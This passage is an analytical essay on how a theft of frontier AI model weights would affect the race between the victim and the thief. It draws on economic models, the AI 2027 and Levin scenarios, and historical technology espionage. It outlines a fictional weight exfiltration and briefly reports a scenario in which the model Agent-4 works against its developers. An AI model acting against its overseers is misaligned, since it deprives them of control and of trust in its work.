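A thief that skips safety work has a shorter delay. If the victim kept the 14-day wait and the thief ignored it, the thief would gain about two weeks by the time AI did all AI research, on Lifland's estimate. A stop of about that length would erase the victim's lead in the original example, but it is much shorter than the 85 days available against a thief with a 60-day-old copy. A faster victim would also extend its lead between the waits. Safety work that continuously uses compute lowers the victim's speed rather than adding a delay, just as serving customers does. Carelessness can also slow the thief, which may have to abandon a training run and start again, as OpenAI did.

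### How the victim can respond

A victim can respond only to a theft that it notices in time, and a quick alarm doesn't guarantee that the victim can stop the theft quickly. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours. In that time, an intruder could move Dean's 2 terabytes of weights over a connection of about 1.8 gigabits per second, though the gap in OpenAI's filtering may have been far too narrow for a transfer at that rate.

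Once the victim knows about the theft, its simplest response is to move compute from serving customers to research. The developer in Larsen and Dean's example uses 64% of its compute to improve its models. If it raised that share to 90%, its research would go about 19% faster under the square-root assumption. A victim with a speed of 10 would then recover the 7.3 ordinary months lost in the table in less than four months. But it would lose revenue that it might need to buy chips.

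The victim could also merge its project with a rival's. Merging with a developer of the same size would double its compute, make it 41% faster, and immediately give it the rival's methods. But two companies with different code and hardware can't combine immediately. If the merger stopped research for a month, the victim would lose 10 ordinary months of progress and need about 2.4 months at the higher speed to make up the loss. Amodei noted in September that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult without government support.

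A government could retaliate by sabotaging the thief's data centres, as the American government tries to do in *AI 2027*, or by cutting off its supply of chips, either of which would slow the thief. In a one-day outage, the thief loses 7.07 ordinary days of progress and the victim loses 10. If attacks stopped both sides for equally long, they would therefore help the thief, which is the slower side. The victim should retaliate only if it can do more damage than it suffers.

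The victim might instead slow down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies need to slow down enough to navigate the coming period safely, but that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A known theft makes it harder to do both. Lifland prefers to pause immediately and try to negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development only as fast as it must to avoid losing. A theft raises that minimum speed because it makes the thief faster.

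If the victim doesn't notice the theft, it does none of these things. It avoids the disruption of an investigation and a lockdown, but it also overestimates its lead when it makes plans. In the running example, it would think it could stop for 127 days before the thief passed it, when it could stop for only 13. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A company that planned a long pause based on that lead would risk being overtaken during the pause if a thief had secretly removed most of the lead.

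### What economic models say about effort

The analysis so far has assumed that each side's resources determine its speed. Economists who study research races also ask how hard each side chooses to work, given what it knows about the other. The three models below predate modern AI, and each depends on an assumption that a theft can change.

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, consider firms that accumulate knowledge towards a patent and can pay more to go faster. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, even a small head start can decide the race. The leader can respond to any burst of effort by the follower, so the follower expects to lose and gives up, and the leader then proceeds at a comfortable pace. The follower can leapfrog the leader if the leader learns of the follower's effort only after a delay,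 or if discoveries depend on luck and an early one puts the follower in front.

Here the result depends on whether the leader can react before the follower passes it. Secrecy may decide this, though having the same model doesn't, because an undetected theft gives the follower a chance to pass before the leader reacts. If the victim in the running example worked at a comfortable half speed, it would keep its lead for only about six weeks. If it noticed the theft within a month, it could speed up and stay ahead. After two months it would already be behind, though it could still recover by working at full speed.

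The prediction that a follower with no hope of winning will give up is less convincing for AI. In a patent race the loser gets nothing, but a state that comes second in AI still gets a powerful technology, and it may fear what happens if it stops trying. It could also use the stolen model for many purposes besides winning the race.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) gives chance a larger role. Two competitors have to get through a series of stages, and more effort makes an early success more likely without guaranteeing it. The leader generally tries harder than the follower, and both try harder when the gap is small. One reason is that pulling clear brings the leader closer to the prize and also lets it avoid a contest that takes a lot of effort, because a distant follower tries less hard.

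This result requires the two sides to face similar costs, value winning similarly and know where the other stands. Having the same AI model makes their research costs more alike, so the theft brings the race closer to meeting the first condition. The theft also narrows the gap between them. If both sides know about the theft, both should speed up, and the victim should speed up more. This supports the symmetric acceleration argument, but it also means a theft can reduce the effort available for safety even if the thief never gets ahead.

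The other two conditions are less certain to hold. A victim that worries about losing control of its AI may try less hard even while it leads, because going faster adds a risk that a reckless thief ignores. A victim that doesn't know about the theft thinks the gap is still wide, and both this model and the 1983 one predict relatively little effort from it in that case.

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how a leading country's success can hold it back. The leader has high wages and long experience with an established technology. Then a new technology appears that will eventually be much better but is at first less productive than the old one is for experienced users, so the leader sensibly keeps the old one. A poorer country has lower wages and less experience to give up, so the new technology is already profitable there. The poorer country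 gets better at the new technology by using it and eventually overtakes the leader.

The leader falls behind only because its experience with the old technology makes switching unattractive at first and helps little with the new one. A theft weakens this mechanism. A laggard with poor models has little to lose by trying a radically different approach, but once it has stolen one of the best models of the established kind, improving that model becomes attractive to it too. In this respect, a laggard that steals nothing is more likely to leapfrog the leader than a thief is.

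Other parts of the mechanism also fit AI research badly. In the model, no firm has a reason to accept losses now so that its country can learn. But a large AI developer keeps much of what it learns, so it can afford to test a new approach while continuing with the old one, and AI agents make such side projects cheaper. The follower in the model has lower costs, whereas sanctions make compute more expensive for a Chinese thief.

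The mechanism would fit better if the new approach needed different hardware. The victim might then have data centres, code and customers that depend on its current chips, while a thief that has to rewrite everything for other chips anyway would lose less by switching. But the victim would also have to be slow to notice that the new approach worked, because its greater compute would help it catch up once it switched.

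## Working through two published scenarios

Two published scenarios give figures for a theft of this kind, and at first they seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American research model and gets a lot of use out of it but stays behind. In a shorter scenario by Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, the side with the copied model has only a fifth of its rival's compute, yet both sides think the side with the copy could easily win.

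### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and keeps it for internal research. China steals the weights in February. Using an insider's credentials, the attackers copy about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. One of OpenBrain's monitoring AIs detects the odd traffic, but too late.

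In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain under favorable conditions. OpenBrain updates the model every day, so the stolen copy is almost current, and Chinese spies have probably been passing on OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years. DeepCent has an awkward mixture of chips, but it uses Agent-2 to work on that problem. In the scenario, it takes only about a month to get nearly as much out of its hardware as the Americans get out of theirs.

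Even so, in August 2027 DeepCent works at only half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10% of the world's compute, and DeepCent uses almost all of it, while OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent is two months behind, and its AI gives it a research multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

The calendar lag has therefore fallen from six months to two. The progress lead also depends on OpenBrain's speed during the months that separate the two companies. Dean's April figures give OpenBrain a multiplier of 5 and DeepCent a multiplier of 4. OpenBrain's multiplier was 4 in March, so DeepCent is about a month behind in April.

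| Date in the scenario | Calendar lag | OpenBrain's multiplier over that time | Progress lead (ordinary months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | 1.5 | 9 |
| February 2027, before the theft | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 | about 12 |
| April 2027 | 1 month | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 20 to 50 |

At first the theft shrinks both the lag and the lead. Then OpenBrain's research accelerates, and by August a two-month gap contains more progress than a six-month gap did before. If OpenBrain's speed rose by a steady percentage each week over the summer, the lead in August is about 33 ordinary months. DeepCent is therefore closer to OpenBrain than it was before the theft when the gap is measured in calendar time, but further behind when it is measured in progress.

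The theft has still helped DeepCent a great deal. If DeepCent had stayed exactly six months behind, it would have trailed by roughly 55 ordinary months in August.

Measuring the lead in ordinary months becomes less meaningful later in the year. Dean gives multipliers of 1,000 and 200 for December, which would put OpenBrain hundreds of ordinary months ahead. At recent rates, that would be more progress than Davidson and Houlden guess is left before software reaches its ceiling.

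### How much of the gap comes from compute

Moving at half the pace with half the compute suggests that research speed is proportional to compute. If speed varies as compute to the power e, the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute, then (1/2)^e = 1/2, so e is 1. The running example uses an elasticity of 0.5, so a thief with half the victim's compute works at 71% of the victim's speed.

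An elasticity of 1 is probably too high, because the two companies don't have equally good models in August. DeepCent's multiplier of 10 that month equals OpenBrain's in June. So AI seems to help both companies about equally when their models are equally good, and DeepCent is slower in August largely because its model is older. DeepCent's compute shortage is still an underlying cause, since it helps explain why the company fell behind again after the theft.

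The growth of the lag gives a better estimate. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent about one month behind OpenBrain in April, two in August and, in the ending where OpenBrain races on, three in November. The lag grows by two months in seven, or about 0.29 months per month. DeepCent therefore covers in one month what OpenBrain covered in about 0.71 months, so its speed is about 71% of OpenBrain's at the same level, and the elasticity is about 0.5.

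The close match with the running example is partly luck, because the scenario's numbers are rough. DeepCent's multiplier of 200 in December would put it less than two months behind rather than three. And for DeepCent to work at half OpenBrain's pace with a multiplier of 10 against 25, its researchers would have to be 25% faster than OpenBrain's without AI, which can hardly be intended. Sabotage also explains some of the lag. Dean assumes that American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 10% in August and 40% by December, so the effect of compute alone may be smaller than estimated.

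The table shows the thief's lag six months after the theft for different elasticities, assuming that the theft makes the two sides exactly level.

| Thief's compute relative to the victim's | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months | 1.0 month |
| 0.8 | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 1.1 | thief ahead | thief ahead | thief ahead |

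With a weaker elasticity, the thief stays closer to the victim but still behind. *AI 2027* gives the thief half the victim's compute. A pooled Chinese project might now have 0.6 to 0.8 times OpenAI's compute, so the lag after a theft might grow more slowly than in the scenario.

### Why China steals only one model

*AI 2027* also considered having China steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and called the decision a toss-up. It settled on one theft, mainly because OpenBrain and the American security agencies could quickly make another theft much harder and slower, and because China is only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so it has less to gain from stealing again.

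The second reason looks weak when measured in ordinary months, because getting OpenBrain's newest model in August would save DeepCent about 33 of them, nearly three times the lead it faced in February. But the two reasons are stronger together. After the first theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying the 10 terabytes of Agent-3 would take more than three months. DeepCent is two months behind, so it would already have a better model by the time the copy was finished.

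This argument depends on how long the copying takes. Someone who commented on the scenario before its release now thinks China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, because developers are moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and thieves may be able to compress what they take. If the copying took one month, a second theft would halve DeepCent's lag. DeepCent would still be behind unless it could add enough good methods of its own.

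The argument also depends on OpenBrain noticing the first theft, which it does the same morning in the scenario. Dean polled ten participants in a security workshop, who gave a 47% chance that the American government would learn of such a theft within a month. If OpenBrain didn't notice, China could steal each new model too.

### How OpenBrain loses its lead anyway

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using its newest model, Agent-4. The company's researchers have found signs that the model is working against them. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4, which made research 70 times faster, and trains a more transparent model that makes research only 20 times faster. By December, the two companies have similarly capable AI.

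The timing roughly matches what the lag implies. OpenBrain was two months ahead, and DeepCent, at 71% of OpenBrain's speed, would need about 2.8 months to make the same progress. OpenBrain also went back to a weaker model, which shortens the time DeepCent needs to catch up.

OpenBrain retakes the lead by February 2028, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. By then the President has used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to shut down the five trailing American projects and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent. Under the running example's equations, it would have recovered even with its earlier twofold advantage, but more slowly.

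### What the scenario can and can't support

AI 2027 is not evidence that the symmetric argument is right, because DeepCent's share of the compute, its pace after the theft and the number of thefts are all assumptions. Under those assumptions, DeepCent could pass OpenBrain only if OpenBrain stopped or slowed down for long enough. The scenario is more useful as a check on whether a detailed story about a theft is internally consistent, and this one mostly is.

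About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the story. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise begins in April 2027, after China has stolen the weights of a superhuman coder. The project chose this starting point because it is the last period in the scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. The exercises therefore can't show that a theft is likely. They could show how often the thief wins, but the project mentions only that most of them end in superintelligence, not who builds it.

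Some outside evidence supports the assumption that a theft would happen. At a November 2024 workshop on AI security, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people do, though they also know more about it.

*AI 2027*'s forecasts have changed several times since publication. Its median date for a superhuman coder moved 1.5 years later in July 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the original research, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their estimates about 1.5 years earlier in April 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a newer scenario that recommends a policy instead of making a prediction, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. These revisions have little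 bearing on who would win after a theft, because a later date matters to that question mainly if one side builds data centres faster in the meantime.

### Levin's race between X and Y

In Levin's scenario, the two sides, X and Y, can be companies or countries. X has a model that automates about 90% of AI research. Y has the model's weights too, and X knows this. Working at full speed, X needs about four months to train a significantly better model and another four to train one that is basically superintelligent. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so it needs 20 months for each step. The scenario therefore has an elasticity of 1, which is unfavorable to Y.

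Neither side knows these times exactly, and each knows less about the other than about itself. These are their 80% intervals for a single step:

| | X's step | Y's step |
|---|---|---|
| X's estimate | 2 to 8 months | 5 to 80 months |
| Y's estimate | 1 to 16 months | 10 to 40 months |

X's interval for its own time is 2 to 8 months. Y's times are five times X's, but X's interval for Y is wider than 10 to 40 months because X is unsure about Y's project as well as about the difficulty of the step.

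Levin concludes that both sides think it "easily possible" for Y to win. X can imagine taking 8 months while Y takes 5, and Y can imagine taking 10 months while X takes 16. But these are times for one step, and both sides have to take two. Overlapping intervals also don't show how likely Y is to win. Y would have to be unusually fast and X unusually slow at the same time.

### Shared difficulty and separate luck

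X might need eight months for a step instead of four because the next model is harder to build than anyone expected. It would then be harder for Y too, since both sides start from the same model and are trying to build the same thing. If X needs eight months, Y needs 40, and if X needs only two, Y still needs ten. Uncertainty about how hard the step is, however large, therefore never lets Y win.

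Y can win only through luck that affects one side and not the other. For example, X might lose a long training run to a hidden fault, or one of Y's agents might find an unusually good method. Levin's intervals combine this kind of uncertainty with the kind that affects both sides, so we can't tell from them how often Y would win.

We can work out the chance for one step by assuming that each side's time has a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the time follows a normal bell curve, so that taking twice the median time is as likely as taking half of it. If the 80% interval runs from half the median to twice the median, the logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.28 = 0.54. If it runs from a quarter to four times the median, the standard deviation is 1.08. When the two sides' luck is independent,

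chance that Y finishes first = Φ(−ln R / √(s_X² + s_Y²)),

where R is Y's median time divided by X's, s_X and s_Y are the two standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With R = 5 and both standard deviations at 0.54, the value is −1.61/0.76 = −2.1, and Y's chance is about 2%.

| Assumption about the step | Chance that Y finishes first |
|---|---|
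| All uncertainty is about shared difficulty | 0% |
| Twofold ranges, half the variance shared | 0.1% |
| Twofold ranges, all independent | 2% |
| The same, but Y's range is fourfold | 9% |
| Twofold ranges, but speed varies as the square root of compute | 15% |
| Twofold ranges, but Y has half of X's compute | 18% |

Levin's own intervals give the 9% whichever side does the calculation, because each side has a twofold range for itself and a fourfold range for the other. That is too high to ignore, but "easily possible" suggests a higher figure. The 9% is also an upper estimate for these intervals, since some of the uncertainty is surely shared.

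The difference between 2% and 9% comes from X's ignorance about Y rather than any strength of Y's. X could therefore reduce its fear by learning more about Y's project, without speeding up its own. But what it learned could also increase its fear, if Y were further along than X thought.

If luck in the second step is independent of luck in the first, Y is less likely to win the two-step race than a one-step race. It wins the whole race about 2% of the time with Levin's intervals, and well under 1% of the time with twofold ranges throughout. If the luck persists, perhaps because one side turns out to have a much better research organisation, the one-step figures apply to the whole race.

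Compute matters more than any of this. With half of X's compute, Y wins a step almost one time in five, even though both sides know their own and each other's projects fairly well. Levin accepts that theft matters less if it takes a huge amount of compute to get from nearly automated AI research to a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### What the fear of losing costs

Levin's main point is that X will have less time for safety if it thinks Y might pass it, whether or not Y actually would. This still holds under a lower estimate of Y's chances.

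If Y doesn't have the weights, Levin estimates that Y would need about 18 months to build a similar model, with an 80% interval of 12 to 24. X can then be fairly confident of having at least 17 months: 12 before Y has a comparable model and five for Y's fastest plausible step. X needs only eight months at full speed, so it can spend more than half its compute on safety. It also has time to negotiate with Y and develop ways to check that both sides keep an agreement. Once Y has the weights, X can count on only five months.

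X would be very cautious to plan around these numbers, since they put Y at the fast end of every interval and count only one of its two steps. On median times, Y would need 40 months after the theft and 58 without it, which leaves X a wide margin in either case. But a government that expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy may well plan for something close to the worst case.

Once Y has the model, slowing down for safety also puts X's lead at greater risk. If X moves half its compute to safety, each of its steps takes eight months instead of four. Y's chance of finishing a step first rises from 2% to 12% with twofold ranges, or from 9% to 22% with Levin's intervals. Without the theft, X could work at half speed and finish both steps in about 16 months, typically before Y had a comparable first model.

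Whether X would still choose caution depends on how its leaders compare losing the race with extinction. Levin supposes that the leaders on each side consider losing better, but "maybe not by that much". Suppose, as an invented example, that X's leaders think losing is 80% as bad as an AI catastrophe. With Levin's intervals, moving half the compute to safety raises the chance of losing a step by 13 percentage points, which they would weigh the same as about 11 points of catastrophe risk. They would therefore move the compute only if the extra safety work reduced catastrophe risk by more than that.

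If all the uncertainty were shared, the same caution would not reduce X's chance of staying ahead, because at half speed it would still be 2.5 times as fast as Y. A victim that mistakes shared difficulty for luck may therefore give up safety work without gaining anything in the race. It can make this mistake just by noticing that two wide intervals overlap.

The fear is also self-reinforcing, because Y has a reason to work at full speed if it thinks it can win, and X knows this. Neither side can verify a promise by the other to spend half its compute on safety, so neither has much reason to believe one.

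A possible objection is that X might not use a longer lead for safety. Levin worries about this too, particularly that X might work in secret and use its lead to seize power. *AI 2027* illustrates this objection. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, it is three months ahead in November, and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees.

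But in that ending, fear of losing the lead had already influenced OpenBrain's decisions, even though DeepCent never gets in front. A month earlier, the committee voted 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, and the main argument for continuing was that DeepCent was only two months behind. If two of the six had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have slowed down. They might well have done so if China had never stolen Agent-2 and DeepCent had still been six months behind.

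## What past thefts of technology show

A scenario's outcome depends on its assumptions about the thief. For past thefts of technology, we know who ended up ahead, although it is often hard to say how much the theft contributed.

### East Germany's spies

The best data come from East Germany. Its foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in the working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, count 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. More than half of the items were about computers and electronics. By 1970 East German engineers had taken apart and copied more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360.

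Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 industries and calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. They then looked at whether an industry that had received more stolen information gained on its West German counterpart over the next three years. They adjusted for how far behind the industry started and how much each country was patenting.

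The East German industries that received more stolen information did become more productive relative to their West German counterparts. In the published version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2022), an American think tank, reports that one standard deviation more stolen information narrowed an industry's productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 percentage points.

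The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. The working paper checks for this in two ways. One uses only the information that could be predicted from where informants already worked in 1970, before the Stasi could respond to later events. The other uses cases in which an informant stopped reporting, perhaps often because of a lost job or the risk of arrest. Both give larger effects than the simple comparison. Glitz and Meyersson also tested whether the stolen information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received it. Overall, it did not. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the study covers only 16 industries.

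The gain from espionage was small compared with the gap. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. The published estimate implies that the ratio would have been about 3.3 without espionage. If productivity grows by 2% a year, the spying was worth about seven years of growth, and East Germany was still more than fifty years behind. Much of that gap came from central planning and trade embargoes, which stolen documents could do little to change.

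In computers and electronics, where the Stasi collected the most intelligence, West Germany's advantage over East Germany grew from a factor of 4.8 in 1972 to 5.2 in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have grown to 6.6 without the spying. The theft helped East Germany a great deal, but West Germany was still advancing faster.

An item of stolen information had about twelve times as much effect in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West German level as in the quarter where it was furthest behind. In the furthest-behind quarter, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers near the frontier were better able to use what they received. Most of the material was of little use. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they graded as "very valuable", and these few seem to account for much of the gain.

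East German industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents of their own, which suggests that theft was replacing research. Meyersson told the journal *Science*, in remarks quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis is harsher. She thinks that easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research, so that East Germany's attempt to make a 1-megabit memory chip in the 1980s became a fiasco. Macrakis and the economists mostly agree on the facts. According to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017), Macrakis said that they had quantified what her own work had found qualitatively. They disagree about whether the spying was a success if East Germany still fell behind, only more slowly.

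### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union stole something closer to a finished product. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb followed that design and was tested in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

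Getting uranium and building reactors delayed the Soviet bomb more than the design did. The Soviet Union had very little uranium at first. It started its first experimental reactor in December 1946 and its first reactor for making plutonium in 1948. When it finally tested one bomb, the United States had well over a hundred. A thief that has stolen model weights but has too few chips is in a similar position.

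The next contest, over the hydrogen bomb, was much closer, and who won depends on what we count.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fission bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | United States, by 49 months |
| First two-stage hydrogen explosion | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, by 36 months |
| First test with solid fusion fuel | March 1954 | August 1953 | Soviet Union, by 7 months |
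| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union, by 6 months |

Both Soviet firsts are less impressive than they look. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building and no aircraft could have carried it, but its explosion was about 25 times as powerful as the Soviet one of 1953, which got most of its energy from fission. In 1954, the US Air Force had a few hydrogen bombs that it could have dropped, before either side had tested one by dropping it from an aircraft.

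Still, the Soviet Union went from four years behind to arguably level in four years, and stolen secrets explain little of this. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but those ideas did not work. The 1953 bomb used a layered design by the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov and a solid fuel proposed by another, Vitaly Ginzburg. This resembles the case in which a thief adds good methods of its own to what it stole. The theft brought the Soviet Union into the race earlier, and its own scientists then reached some of the later milestones first.

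A milestone can also be a poor measure of who is ahead. The Soviet Tu-144, a supersonic airliner, first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before the Anglo-French Concorde. Soviet agents had been collecting Concorde documents for years, though how much the designers used them is disputed. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, while Concorde did so for 27 years.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

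In 1949 a determined state could build an atomic bomb from a good description. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become much harder for the most advanced weapons because they are now much more complex. They point out that Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, even though it had far more access to foreign technology and was spying on a large scale.

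Andrea and Mauro Gilli explained the reasons in an interview with Gady (2019). Stolen designs leave out many technical details and may be out of date. They often don't cover how to make the special materials or how to get the parts to work together. Much of that knowledge has never been written down and is spread across a very large number of people. An impurity in a turbine blade or a small error in a cooling hole can destroy an engine. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

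The objection the Gillis heard most often was that a state can copy anything if it wants to badly enough. They reply that some skills take a long time to learn, however much a government wants them. Robert Farley, a political scientist, objected instead that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis answer that second place may be worth little in this field, because a few badly tightened fasteners can make an aircraft visible to radar. This is a good answer for stealth fighters, but it is less convincing for technologies such as AI models, where a slightly worse product is usually still very useful.

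The Gillis' example has also weakened with time. China has since built hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters, most of them with Chinese engines, and two new tailless Chinese aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. The difficulty of copying seems to have delayed China by a couple of decades without stopping it, and that delay was enough to keep the United States ahead for most of that time. Even Michael Horowitz, who has criticised the Gillis' article, accepts in *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) that the United States has led the world in precision strike for decades.

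With a simpler weapon, the armed drone, the copier did get ahead in one respect, which was sales. Penn Today's *China's beating the U.S. to market on combat drones* describes the case and quotes Horowitz as saying that American leadership is "not inevitable". But China won customers partly because the United States had for years refused to sell armed drones to many of the countries that wanted them.

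Most of the problems that the Gillis describe don't apply to model weights. Unlike a jet engine, a model can be reproduced by copying a file, and the copy is exactly as good as the original as soon as it runs. Their argument does apply when the thief has to train a successor, which requires skills that the victim's staff never wrote down.

### When the taker did end up ahead

The United States is the clearest case of a country that took technology and later overtook its source. The historian Doron Ben-Atar, quoted by Glitz and Meyersson, writes that the country became the world's industrial leader by "illicitly appropriating mechanical and scientific innovations from Europe". In the late eighteenth century Britain banned the export of textile machines and forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. One such worker, Samuel Slater, left anyway in 1789 and rebuilt British spinning machines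 from memory in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills around 1811, memorised how the power looms worked, and helped open a factory in Massachusetts a few years later.

The United States did overtake Britain in manufacturing, but much later. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that in 1880 Britain still had 23% of the world's manufacturing and the United States 15%. By 1900 Britain had 18% and the United States 24%. That was about a century after Slater's voyage, so the stolen machines can't have put America in front. The main change in between was America's size. Its population was under 4 million in 1790, passed the United Kingdom's in the 1850s and reached about 76 million in 1900, nearly twice the United Kingdom's. The United States also had cheap land, coal and iron ore, a huge internal market behind high tariffs, and its own methods of making standardised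 parts.

Cotton is an even better example. America had taken more technology in cotton than in any other industry, yet Britain remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth until after the First World War. America pulled ahead in industries such as steel, where it passed Britain in the 1880s by building more and larger plants.

Historians have long criticised British cotton firms for keeping old spinning machines while American firms bought newer ones. Others answer that the old machines were a sensible choice for firms with plenty of skilled spinners. If so, this is the mechanism that Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon describe, in which the leader's experience makes switching unattractive. Under either explanation, the theft didn't cause British firms to keep their old machines.

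The American chemical industry caught up faster. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, mention that it reached the frontier by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them. But the United States also seized German chemical patents during the First World War, Germany then lost a second war, and the industry's main raw material changed from coal to oil, which America had plenty of. These other advantages make it hard to tell how much the trade secrets contributed.

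In both industries, theft gave the follower a start, and its larger resources accounted for most of its later progress. Those resources let it advance faster than the leader, which fits the condition for overtaking. A thief that could build more data centres than its victim would be following the American example, but most of the likely thieves have far less compute.

### Whether theft weakens the victim

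The symmetric argument also assumes that theft doesn't reduce the victim's resources. Kao and Tadepalli have evidence that it may. They collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage against American companies. The information reached its intended recipients in 126 of them, and China was the suspected beneficiary in about four fifths of the cases. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% compared with other companies in the same industry. Neither fell after unsuccessful attempts, which makes it more likely that the theft caused the decline.

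Suppose the same thing happened to the victim in the running example and its research compute fell by 40%. Its speed would drop from 10 to 10 × √0.6 ≈ 7.7, just above the thief's 7.07. Its lead would grow by about 0.7 ordinary months per calendar month instead of 2.93. If the loss were somewhat larger, or the thief had slightly more compute, the thief would be faster.

The effect is likely to be smaller in AI. The revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend little on research, where one key technology can stay valuable for years. Research spending fell only in industries with many competitors, and few companies compete at the frontier of AI. The fall also took years, whereas the race after a theft may last months. The estimate for research is also less certain than the estimate for revenue, because a direct comparison of successful and failed thefts showed no clear difference between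 them.

The thieves don't seem to have gained the exports that their victims lost. Over ten years, American exports in the affected industries fell by 60%, but Chinese exports ended up about where they would have been without the thefts. Kao and Tadepalli conclude that Chinese companies were unable to take full advantage of the stolen technology. But they could study only thefts that were discovered and made public, and a thief that nobody caught may well have done better.

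### Distillation, the nearest present case

Chinese AI companies can distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, without stealing any weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that the practice has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it in training repeatedly.

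Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. The US government objects to its scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three US security agencies published an advisory on 8 September that accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. American officials had already complained at talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and made no firm promises.

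A US official told Reuters that Washington considers copying answers the main reason why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of these people is neutral, and nobody has published a test that would settle how much of China's progress came from copying. DeepSeek's savings in training compute suggest that Chinese companies also have good methods of their own, since copying answers doesn't make hardware more efficient.

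The examples in the documents are modest. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. In a paper from February 2026, written with the delivery company Meituan, researchers used GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, to produce plans for teams of AI agents. Imitating a model that old does not get a developer to the frontier, but companies that distil the newest models have reason not to write papers about it.

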